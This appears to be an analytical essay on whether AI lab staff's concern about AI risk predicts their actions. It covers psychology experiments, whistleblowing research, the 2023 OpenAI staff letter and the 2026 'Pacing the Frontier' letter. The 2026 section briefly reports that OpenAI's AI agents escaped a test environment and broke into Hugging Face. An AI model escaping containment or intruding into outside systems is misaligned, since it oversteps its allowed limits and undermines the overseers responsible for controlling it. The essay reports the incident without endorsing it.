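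The situation made much more difference. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo varied it across five groups of 100.

| Situation | Refused |
|---|---|
| Alone with the experimenter | 21% |
| Told that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Had just refused an unethical request from a professor | 42% |
| Would also have to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Two other students in the room refused | 76% |

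According to the study's regression, a student with an average authoritarianism score had about a 20% chance of refusing when alone, and one who scored a standard deviation lower had about a 27% chance. The presence of two rebels, played by actors, raised the refusal rate to 76%. Hearing that someone else had refused made no reliable difference.

A refusal also may not reflect moral concern. One student who faced the extra meetings thought the research was valuable and refused only to avoid attending them. Two others said they would have written the message if the actors had not objected. A count of refusals, or resignations, meant to measure moral concern would include people like these.

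### From a gap to a correlation

Predictions can still be useful when they differ greatly from conduct. If everyone overestimates their courage by the same amount, the people who predict the most courage will still show the most. To test whether predictions track conduct, researchers need to record both for the same people and calculate the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two measures have no linear relationship.

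The gap does limit how high the correlation can be. Suppose the same 100 students had both predicted and acted, with the Palermo totals, and all 21 who refused had predicted that they would. Another 65 would have predicted refusal and then complied, so the correlation between the yes-or-no prediction and the act would be only 0.21, the highest possible with these totals. Asking people how sure they were might give a higher correlation, if the 21 were surer than the 65.

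Research on whether attitudes predict behaviour is less discouraging overall. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed earlier studies and found that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. In 1995, Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* pooled the results of 88 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.38.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so r = 0.4 means 16%. The other 84% reflects other factors and measurement error. Still, a correlation of 0.4 is more useful than 16% sounds. If half of a group holds an attitude and half performs the act, a correlation of 0.4 means that 70% of those with the attitude act, compared with 30% of those without it.

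When an act is rare, its correlation with an attitude can be small even if the attitude makes the act much more likely. In the first section's invented lab, concerned employees were 13.5 times as likely to resign as their colleagues, but the correlation between concern and resignation is only 0.10.

Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, found a higher average correlation between attitudes and behaviour, 0.52, across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. They included only studies in which people formed an attitude to something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a proposed university exam, and could then act on it. The attitudes and acts measured were usually closely matched in subject, and Kraus found almost the same average in studies with such a match. Attitudes to a specific behaviour, such as voting for the exam, correlated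 with behaviour at 0.58, compared with 0.44 for attitudes to the thing itself.

Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether changing people's intentions would change their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pools 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then compared their behaviour with a control group's. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, roughly half as much.

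### Whether mixed feelings weaken the link

Glasman and Albarracín also compared people who had received or considered only one side of an issue with people who had considered both. Attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.57 for people with one-sided information and 0.43 for those with two-sided information, so they accounted for 32% and 18% of the variance in behaviour, respectively.

Their explanation is that one-sided attitudes are more stable. A person who has heard only good things about a policy will remember good things whenever the subject comes up. Someone who has heard both sides may think of the benefits when answering a survey and the dangers when acting, or the reverse. Likewise, an engineer with mixed feelings about AI might sound calm when answering a questionnaire after a medical breakthrough and alarmed a month later after a bad safety test.

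How much people cared about the issue also mattered. Glasman and Albarracín combined several indicators of motivation, including whether the issue affected participants' own goals, and adjusted for other differences between the studies.

| Motivation to think about the issue | One-sided information | Two-sided information |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Moderate | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.66 | 0.50 |

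Highly motivated people who had considered both sides still acted on their attitudes about as consistently as the average participant. Two-sided information reduced their consistency somewhat, but less than it did for moderately motivated people. This pattern is tentative because the statistical test fell short of the usual threshold (p < 0.09).

People can hear both sides of an issue and firmly choose one, so receiving two-sided information doesn't necessarily make them ambivalent. Christopher Armitage, Mark Conner, Paul Sparks and their colleagues studied ambivalence more directly, mostly in relation to diet, and often found that ambivalent attitudes predicted behaviour less well. Glasman and Albarracín cite these results but also experiments that found the opposite. The results may differ because ambivalence can prompt people to think harder and reach a firmer view, if they care enough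 to resolve it.

This suggests that ambivalence among AI lab staff would weaken the link between their attitudes and their conduct, but not eliminate it. How much it would weaken the link is hard to estimate from these experiments. Nearly all of them took place in laboratories with college students, and the researchers observed behaviour no more than about two weeks after measuring attitudes. Few participants are likely to have spent years thinking about the exam proposal.

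### What employees do when they see wrongdoing

Research on real workplaces also finds that intentions to report wrongdoing are easier to explain than actual reporting. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they did. Studies that rely on intentions will therefore tend to make whistleblowers look more predictable than they are.

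The samples in that meta-analysis came from studies with different designs, so the comparison is rough. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, covered both intended and actual reporting in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly a fifth had suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. They said whether they had reported it. The rest imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 to 5.

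Oelrich scored "no" as 1 and "yes" as 5. The 233 witnesses who answered averaged 2.70, so about 42% of them had reported. The average intention to report was 3.35, not far above "undecided". These employees were much less confident than the Amsterdam students that they would report, but the witnesses among them reported far more often than the students did. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the witnesses described their own past conduct and had more than a few minutes to decide.

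Fear of retaliation seemed to matter more in real decisions than in imagined ones. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with 0.32 points less reporting among witnesses, but only 0.08 points less intention to report among people imagining the decision. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because witnesses' answers were placed at 1 or 5 and so varied more than the other group's ratings. Dividing each figure by the spread of that group's answers gives 0.16 for witnesses and 0.07 for the others, so the witnesses' figure is still about double. But when Oelrich counted only people who were "very likely" or "very unlikely" to report, the difference was no longer significant. Witnesses also described their fear afterwards, and those who hadn't reported had a reason to remember it as greater.

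The same survey found little evidence of a typical whistleblower. Gender, seniority and years at the company made no reliable difference. Older employees were more willing to report in theory but did not report more often. Employees at companies with more compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, training and a compliance officer, were more likely to report.

Other research points to circumstances too. Fischer et al. (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, list three that earlier studies found to increase reporting: more serious wrongdoing, larger financial incentives, and a workplace that approves of reporting. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) note that employees mostly hold back because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change, and argue that employees look to supervisors and coworkers for cues. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe the decision as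 a trade-off between fairness and loyalty, in which someone who disapproves of what a colleague did may still stay silent out of loyalty to the group.

### How far this carries over to AI labs

Lab staff differ from the Palermo students in several ways that should make their attitudes a better guide to conduct. Kraus found stronger links between attitudes and behavior when the attitudes were certain, stable and based on direct experience, and when the people studied were not students. Many lab staff have argued about AI risk for years and test the models themselves. They can also take weeks over a decision, consult a lawyer or a friend, and find out which channels exist, while the students had minutes to respond to a strange request they had never faced before.

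Other differences should weaken the link:

- **The wrong is less clear.** The Palermo experimenter announced that he would endanger people and deceive them. A lab employee may see only a shortened test or a disputed judgement about risk. The Psychologist, in a digest of a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli and colleagues, recommends teaching employees what counts as sufficient evidence to speak out. A 10% estimate of human extinction may be sincere, but it is not evidence that the employer broke a rule.
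- **The victims are remote.** In an earlier experiment by Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, participants had to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, and only 30% went along to the end. The possible victims of a future AI system are not in the room. The procedures differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.
- **Acting costs far more.** The students risked an awkward moment. Employees who report often suffer significant harm, according to Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, a review of research on the aftermath. Money counts as well. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that financial rewards made people more likely to report. Valuable stock that an employee would lose by leaving presumably pushes the other way.
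- **Staff may answer in private and act in public.** In Glasman and Albarracín's data, attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.54 when both were private or both public, and at 0.37 when the two settings clashed. An anonymous survey followed by an open resignation is a clash of this kind.

It is harder to say how the severity of the possible harm would affect reporting by AI lab staff. People report wrongdoing more readily when it is serious, and nothing would be more serious than human extinction. But the evidence for this comes from cases where someone had already observed the wrongdoing, and a catastrophe that may never happen could have less effect.

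Writing the deceptive message could not have made the sensory deprivation study safer, so complying was hard to reconcile with worrying about its participants. Staying at an AI lab, however, can be a way of acting on concern about AI risk. The 77% compliance rate in Amsterdam therefore can't be used to estimate the share of worried lab staff who fail to act on their worry.

These findings suggest that stated concern should predict specific acts that require fairly little sacrifice moderately well, perhaps with a correlation around 0.4, as is typical elsewhere. The correlation is likely to be lower for resigning or reporting, partly because such acts are rare. Employees are also likely to overestimate their own chances of doing either.

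People may be more likely to refuse when their colleagues do. In Palermo, having two actors refuse in the same room more than tripled the rate of refusal, while hearing that an absent person had refused barely changed it. The actors may have set an example or made compliance embarrassing, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If lab staff respond similarly, a worried engineer would be more likely to object after hearing two teammates object in a meeting than after reading about a stranger's resignation.

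## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Monday 20 November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the company's directors reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive they had dismissed three days earlier, and then resigned. The letter is the closest thing there has been to a vote by the whole staff of a frontier lab.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. In 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the commercial company that had grown out of it, and the directors' duty was to the mission, not to investors. About 3% of staff did not sign the letter. One might have expected a larger group to side with the board, or at least to wait for its explanation, because many staff had joined for the mission.

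### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chairman. Brockman quit that day, and three senior researchers followed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Investors, including Microsoft, objected, and the board seemed open to taking Altman back. But according to WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, the board told staff on Sunday night that he would not return, and it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

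Some employees stayed up all night debating what to do. In the letter that circulated on Monday, the signatories demanded that all the directors resign, that the board appoint two new independent lead directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. They complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone. That wording left each signatory some room to stay, but they then wrote that they "will take this step imminently" if the board refused.

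The reported number of signatures on the letter rose within a day from about 500 (Reuters, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns*, 2023) to 738 by 5:10 pm Eastern time (WIRED) and 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The Associated Press (2023) obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, so the exact total is slightly uncertain.

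Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. The staff had demanded that all four resign, but they did not walk out when he stayed.

### Which safety researchers signed

The best-known safety researcher to sign was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. He co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. He was also one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

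Sutskever later testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle whose account of these events is right. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In a 52-page memo to other directors, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". But by Monday he thought "the company would be destroyed" if he did not change sides, according to testimony quoted by CTech. He was still defending his reasons for the dismissal two and a half years later, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

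Murati, who also had serious complaints about Altman, signed the letter too. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, posted on X that the board should resign. But his name was not on a list of 702 signatories published on Monday, though he may have signed later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, did not sign, and later said he agreed that the board should have resigned but disliked details of the letter.

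| Person | View of the dispute | On the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Thought Altman dishonest and voted to dismiss him | Yes |
| Murati | Thought Altman deceptive but wanted him back | Yes |
| Leike | Thought the board should resign | Not among the first 702 |
| Aschenbrenner | Thought the board should resign | No |

The signatures therefore don't reliably separate Altman's admirers from his critics, or the board's supporters from its opponents.

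Some safety researchers may have been slower to sign than other staff. Sutskever and Leike had written a paper with eight colleagues on using one language model to explain how another works. Nine of the ten still worked at OpenAI, and five of the nine (56%) were among the 702 signers, compared with 91% of all staff. If these nine had been as likely to sign as everyone else, four or more of their names would have been missing only about once in 200 times. But an outside observer picked out this group after seeing the list, and anyone who looks at enough small groups will find an unusual one. Leike's post also shows that people whose names were missing did not necessarily support the board.

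Other safety staff felt no conflict. Voss (2023), an engineer hired in 2019 to work on alignment, wrote on Tuesday that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again". Someone with that view would have seen bringing Altman back as good for safety too.

### Why staff sided with Altman

The board had explained little, so staff knew almost nothing about its case against Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in a deposition that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candour, rather than any single cause (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, The Verge). She also recalled learning about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors, gave similar testimony, describing lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

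In one allegation directly about safety, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo covered the same episode, but he admitted in 2025 that he had relied on second-hand information and had not really known whether Altman opposed a review. An employee who was very worried about AI had little evidence that Monday that keeping Altman out would make AI safer.

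Even Murati and Sutskever, who shared the board's complaints, criticized its process. Murati testified that it was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and Sutskever called it rushed. The board's silence about why it had dismissed Altman explains the anger at the directors well. It explains the demand to reinstate him less well, since people who did not know the reasons could have asked for an independent investigation first.

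OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman.

Some staff admitted that money mattered. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees that December. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one who said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. Best of AI's summary of the same article puts typical equity packages at $2 million over four years, on top of salaries starting at about $300,000.

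These remarks show that money influenced some people, but not how many. Nobody has published a comparison of signatures with shareholdings, and it would reveal little because only 23 people did not sign. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares. His lawyer did not let him say what they were worth at the time. By May 2026 they were worth about $7 billion.

According to Wccftech, some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign the letter, and Aschenbrenner said so too. Toner said in 2024 that many staff had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Murati and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed early, so most staff would have seen their own bosses' names on the letter. McCauley testified that she had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

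The pressure to sign probably grew during the day. About 270 staff had not signed when the count stood at 500. By 5:10 pm only 32 remained, and Altman could easily identify them if he returned. A late signature is therefore weaker evidence of support than an early one, but both count equally in the totals.

**Fear of what a collapse would do.** Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to protect humanity should be willing to close a company that endangers humanity. Many staff took the remark as proof that the directors were unfit.

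But if OpenAI had collapsed that week, the same people would probably have continued its research at Microsoft, led by Altman and without a nonprofit board above them. Nadella had promised them resources and said he wanted to move quickly. An employee worried about AI risk could reasonably conclude that Altman was less dangerous at OpenAI than at Microsoft. Murati, who testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", also wanted him back.

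One weakness in this reasoning is that OpenAI was in danger of collapse largely because its staff were threatening to leave. If they had all stayed, Shear could have run the company. But no single employee could make that happen. Each new signature made it more likely that anyone who stayed would have few colleagues left, which gave the next person more reason to sign. Other companies also made leaving easier. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes how Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, joined Nadella in trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

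A former employee told Business Insider that the threat to leave had been "sort of a bluff". Anyone who was bluffing hoped only to frighten the board into giving way. Others may have been sincere, and the signatures don't show who was.

The board's silence and the fear that OpenAI would collapse are the best-supported explanations for why staff signed, because Sutskever and Murati described both under oath and neither was an uncritical supporter of Altman. Money and peer pressure are plausible and surely affected some people, but most of the direct evidence for them comes from anonymous remarks in one article. All four gave staff a reason to sign, so we cannot tell from the total of 747 signatures how much each one mattered.

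### What 747 signatures can show

Of OpenAI's 770 staff, 747 signed the letter, so a signature is very weak evidence of whether someone was concerned about AI risk. Nobody surveyed the staff about this, but suppose that 40% of them, or 308 people, were seriously concerned. The share of signatories who were concerned would then be between 38% (285 of 747), if all 23 people who didn't sign were concerned, and 41% (308 of 747), if none of them were. Learning that someone signed would therefore change the estimated chance that they were concerned by less than two percentage points.

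Only 23 employees did not sign the letter, so if at least 46 people at OpenAI were seriously concerned about AI risk, at least half of them signed. If 230 were, at least 90% of them signed. So unless hardly anyone at OpenAI was worried about AI risk, most of the worried staff joined their colleagues in demanding Altman's return.

They may still have acted in line with their beliefs. Staff deciding whether to sign were choosing between a chief executive and a board, and someone's general view of AI risk is a poor predictor of that choice. Two people equally afraid of AI could disagree about which side was safer. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for a year, switched sides over a weekend because his view of the consequences had changed.

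The letter also records only a stated intention to leave. Because the board gave way, nobody learned how many of the 747 signers would have left. The psychology experiments suggest that people can badly misjudge how they will behave, and some of the signers knew they were bluffing. Brockman, however, had already left with three researchers, and dozens of employees had reportedly announced their resignations after the board appointed Shear.

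In Hirschman's terms, the staff used voice and backed it with a threat of exit. The threat was powerful because they seemed to have little to lose by leaving. Another company had promised everyone a job, and their bosses and most of their colleagues were prepared to go too. California Insider reports that Altman later said at the trial, of the board's power to fire him, that "in practice it didn't quite work". Employees who want their company to slow down for safety usually have no such offer or support from management, so the success of this letter is weak evidence of how they would fare.

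The result did not satisfy everyone who cared about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for more advanced AI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She stayed for another year, until the company dissolved her team. Leike, who had called for the old board to step down, resigned in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024).

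## Pacing the Frontier: the staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the speed of their own work. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is about AI risk itself, while the 2023 OpenAI letter was about who should run the company, so signing the 2026 letter should be better evidence of what someone thinks about that risk.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

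### What the signers asked for

The signers say that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems design better AI systems, progress could speed up until people can no longer understand or control the results. The signers write that society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

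The signers do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some news coverage got this wrong, including a CNN report that ABC11 ran under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

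The letter does not define pacing or specify who would decide when to start. It contains no promise by any company and does not mention extinction. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity" was needed on what pacing meant.

This vagueness helped the letter attract signatures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thought the letter too soft. He complained that its opening sentence glossed over a dispute between experts who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz also preferred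 that wording, but expected that the letter would have lost many signatures with it.

The number of signers therefore depends on the letter's wording, much as the survey results did. It measures how many staff would publicly support preparing for a slowdown, and a letter demanding a slowdown would have had a different list of signers.

### How many signed, and where they worked

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signers and the comments on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous and showed only their employer. Mowshowitz quotes employee numbers that the researcher Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day, which can be used to estimate what share of each workforce had signed.

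| Company | Signers | Of whom anonymous | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Signers who commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 5,567 | 9.6% | 22 (4%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 10,473 | 3.2% | 15 (5%) |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% | 16 (8%) |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | not available | unknown | 14 (23%) |
| Others | 18 | 3 (17%) | not available | unknown | 3 (17%) |
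| Total | 1,134 | 267 (24%) | | | 70 (6%) |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and some staff have none. The Google figure is the number of signers from all of Google, including its cloud business, divided by the headcount of Google DeepMind alone, so the true share at DeepMind is probably below 1.9%. Meta's 62 signers are well under 1% of the whole company, which employs tens of thousands of people, but the relevant comparison would be with the size of its AI division.

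More people signed over the following days. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the latest exact count, 1,324, on 2 August. Later signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Even if all 190 people who signed after the first day had worked at OpenAI, the share of its staff who signed would have reached only 5%.

In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. In July 2026, about 3% signed a letter on the risk that the company was founded to address, although this one didn't commit them to anything. One reason may be that fewer people were directly asked. According to Mowshowitz, the organisers seem to have concentrated on prominent staff, and far more than 4% of the best-known staff at the labs signed. Some employees probably disagreed with the request, and others may not have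 seen the letter before it was published.

So a missing signature is poor evidence that someone is unconcerned, but the totals do limit how many concerned staff can have signed. If 40% of each workforce was seriously concerned, as in the earlier examples, that would be about 2,227 people at Anthropic and 4,189 at OpenAI. At most 24% of the concerned staff at Anthropic and 8% at OpenAI would then have signed by the end of the first day. These limits would be higher if fewer people were concerned.

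Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. That could be because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, or because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other founders had signed. The list of signers isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. No signer from Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, stood out, and Mowshowitz calls xAI the one conspicuous absence.

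### What the 70 comments mention

Seventy signers gave their reasons in public comments. In the count below, a comment mentions risk if the writer describes a danger or expresses worry about AI or the race to build it. It mentions benefit if the writer says AI does or could do good, not just that it is powerful or transformative.

| What the comment mentions | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 37 | "I'm personally quite scared of the pace of progress" (Max Kaufmann, Anthropic) |
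| Both | 9 | "immense benefit and immense risk" (Will Yager, Anthropic) |
| Benefit only | 3 | "AI's potential to improve the world is real" (Klaudia Krawiecka, Meta) |
| Neither | 21 | "Seat belts and speed limits save lives" (Teddy Lee, Anthropic) |

About nine of the 37 risk-only comments are judgement calls, such as a remark by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI that many AI capabilities are "dual use". Without them, the risk-only group would fall to about 28 and still be the largest. A more generous reader could also move a few comments from "neither" to "risk only", since mentioning seat belts, for example, implies a risk of crashes.

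Only 13% of the comments mention both benefit and risk, whereas 41% of the scientists in Bao's survey were ambivalent. The signers may still have been as ambivalent as the scientists. Bao asked everyone about both benefit and risk, while the commenters chose what to write, and people explaining why they signed a warning have little reason to list AI's benefits. The letter itself contains both hope and fear, so everyone who signed it endorsed an ambivalent statement. The commenters were also only 6% of the signers, and perhaps the most worried ones.

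The comments are more useful for showing how much the signers disagreed, which the total number of signatures does not show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be urgent. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.

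Some commenters stated strong concern about frontier AI, publicly and under their own names, while helping to build it. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind its Claude assistant. He reported that the models were doing more of the pretraining work every month, and warned that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Neither said in their comment that they would do anything differently at work.

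### What a signature cost

Most signers ran little risk of angering their employer. Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies.

Companies could also endorse a letter without committing to do anything. OpenAI could therefore support both the staff letter and a different one in favour of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. In late July, 235 companies signed the open-weight letter, and Willison notes that OpenAI signed it later. The two letters do not strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to slow the spread of a capability once anyone can download a model that has it.

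Signing still had some downside, or 267 people would not have hidden their names, but they may not have been hiding from their employers. At Anthropic, almost a quarter of signers were anonymous even though their chief executive's name was near the top of the list. Some may have feared online abuse or trouble with a future employer, or preferred privacy. Anonymity was most common at Google, where 35% of signers withheld their names. News reports did not name Google among the companies endorsing the letter, so its staff had less reason to feel safe, although its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, had signed.

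Meta is the best test, because its leadership was divided. On the day Zhao's signature appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). If signing takes more conviction where the boss disapproves, Meta should have fewer but more committed signers. Meta did have few signers, and 23% of them also wrote a comment, compared with 4% at Anthropic. This fits Campbell's idea that people who perform a harder act hold the attitude more strongly. But the numbers are small, and the organisers may have asked people at Meta for comments so that the list would look less like an Anthropic project. Meta's signers were also no more likely to be anonymous. One would expect more anonymity if they were afraid of Zuckerberg, but staff who were afraid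 may not have signed at all.

Signing this letter ranks near the bottom of the scale of personal sacrifice. It was easier than objecting to a manager about a particular model, because the signers criticised the industry as a whole and made their request to someone else.

### Whether a lab could slow down alone

The signers include people who decide how fast a frontier lab trains its models, but none of them promised to train more slowly, turn down a project or quit. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." OpenAI staff, by contrast, threatened to leave in 2023. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, while this one was trying to change government policy. The reader compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons but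 had little influence on them, despite having built the technology.

The signers reply that a lab that slowed down alone would lose its place to less careful rivals without making the world much safer. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for one lab.

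| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival slows down, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. The scores already include the labs' worry about AI, which is one reason slowing down together scores higher than racing together. Greater concern about a shared race does not change the choice unless it also makes racing less attractive to each lab individually.

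A shared mechanism can change this incentive. Suppose an international body fines any lab that it catches racing. If the fine is F points and the chance of getting caught is q, a lab that races loses an average of q × F points. Racing gains a lab one point in either column, so slowing down becomes the better choice once q × F is more than 1. With a fine of 2, the body would have to catch racing labs more than half the time. The signers ask for technical tools as well as rules because an agreement has little force if nobody can check whether a rival is secretly training a larger model.

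Some signers seem to have had a different situation in mind. Suppose a lab believes that winning the race would be dangerous, so that racing while the rival slows down is worth only 2. It would then rather slow down if the rival does (3 against 2), and would race only if it expected the rival to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. No fine is needed, but each lab needs good reason to believe the other will slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once staff in China, the United States and the different labs saw that everyone else also wanted to slow down.

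In an assurance game, the letter helps even if the government ignores it, because each lab learns what people at the others think, but in a prisoner's dilemma it accomplishes nothing until somebody builds the mechanism. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the US labs paced themselves, which is an obvious difficulty in either case. Few signers came from outside the American companies, so the letter offered little reassurance about China.

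The argument that no lab can slow down alone is strong for a long slowdown but weaker for smaller steps. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a lab can evidently stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. A lab can also move staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this would be in each lab's interest because they all invest too little in safety. Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more openness about how labs train frontier models and use them internally. Executives could do all of this without an international agreement.

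Among the signers, the objection is most awkward for Amodei. In a June 2026 essay, he had written that many safety advocates, Anthropic included, had concentrated on policies that preserve the option to act later, and that "these are not enough". A month later he signed a letter asking for such an option. He could reasonably answer that this request was the most that more than a thousand people from rival companies would agree on, and that he was free to go further on his own.

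Sinofsky's remark is a much weaker criticism of an ordinary engineer, who cannot set the pace of a company or an industry. If that engineer mainly fears the race between labs, asking for a shared mechanism closely matches that fear, perhaps more closely than resigning would. The request is a weaker match for someone worried about their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", but the letter asks nothing of Google.

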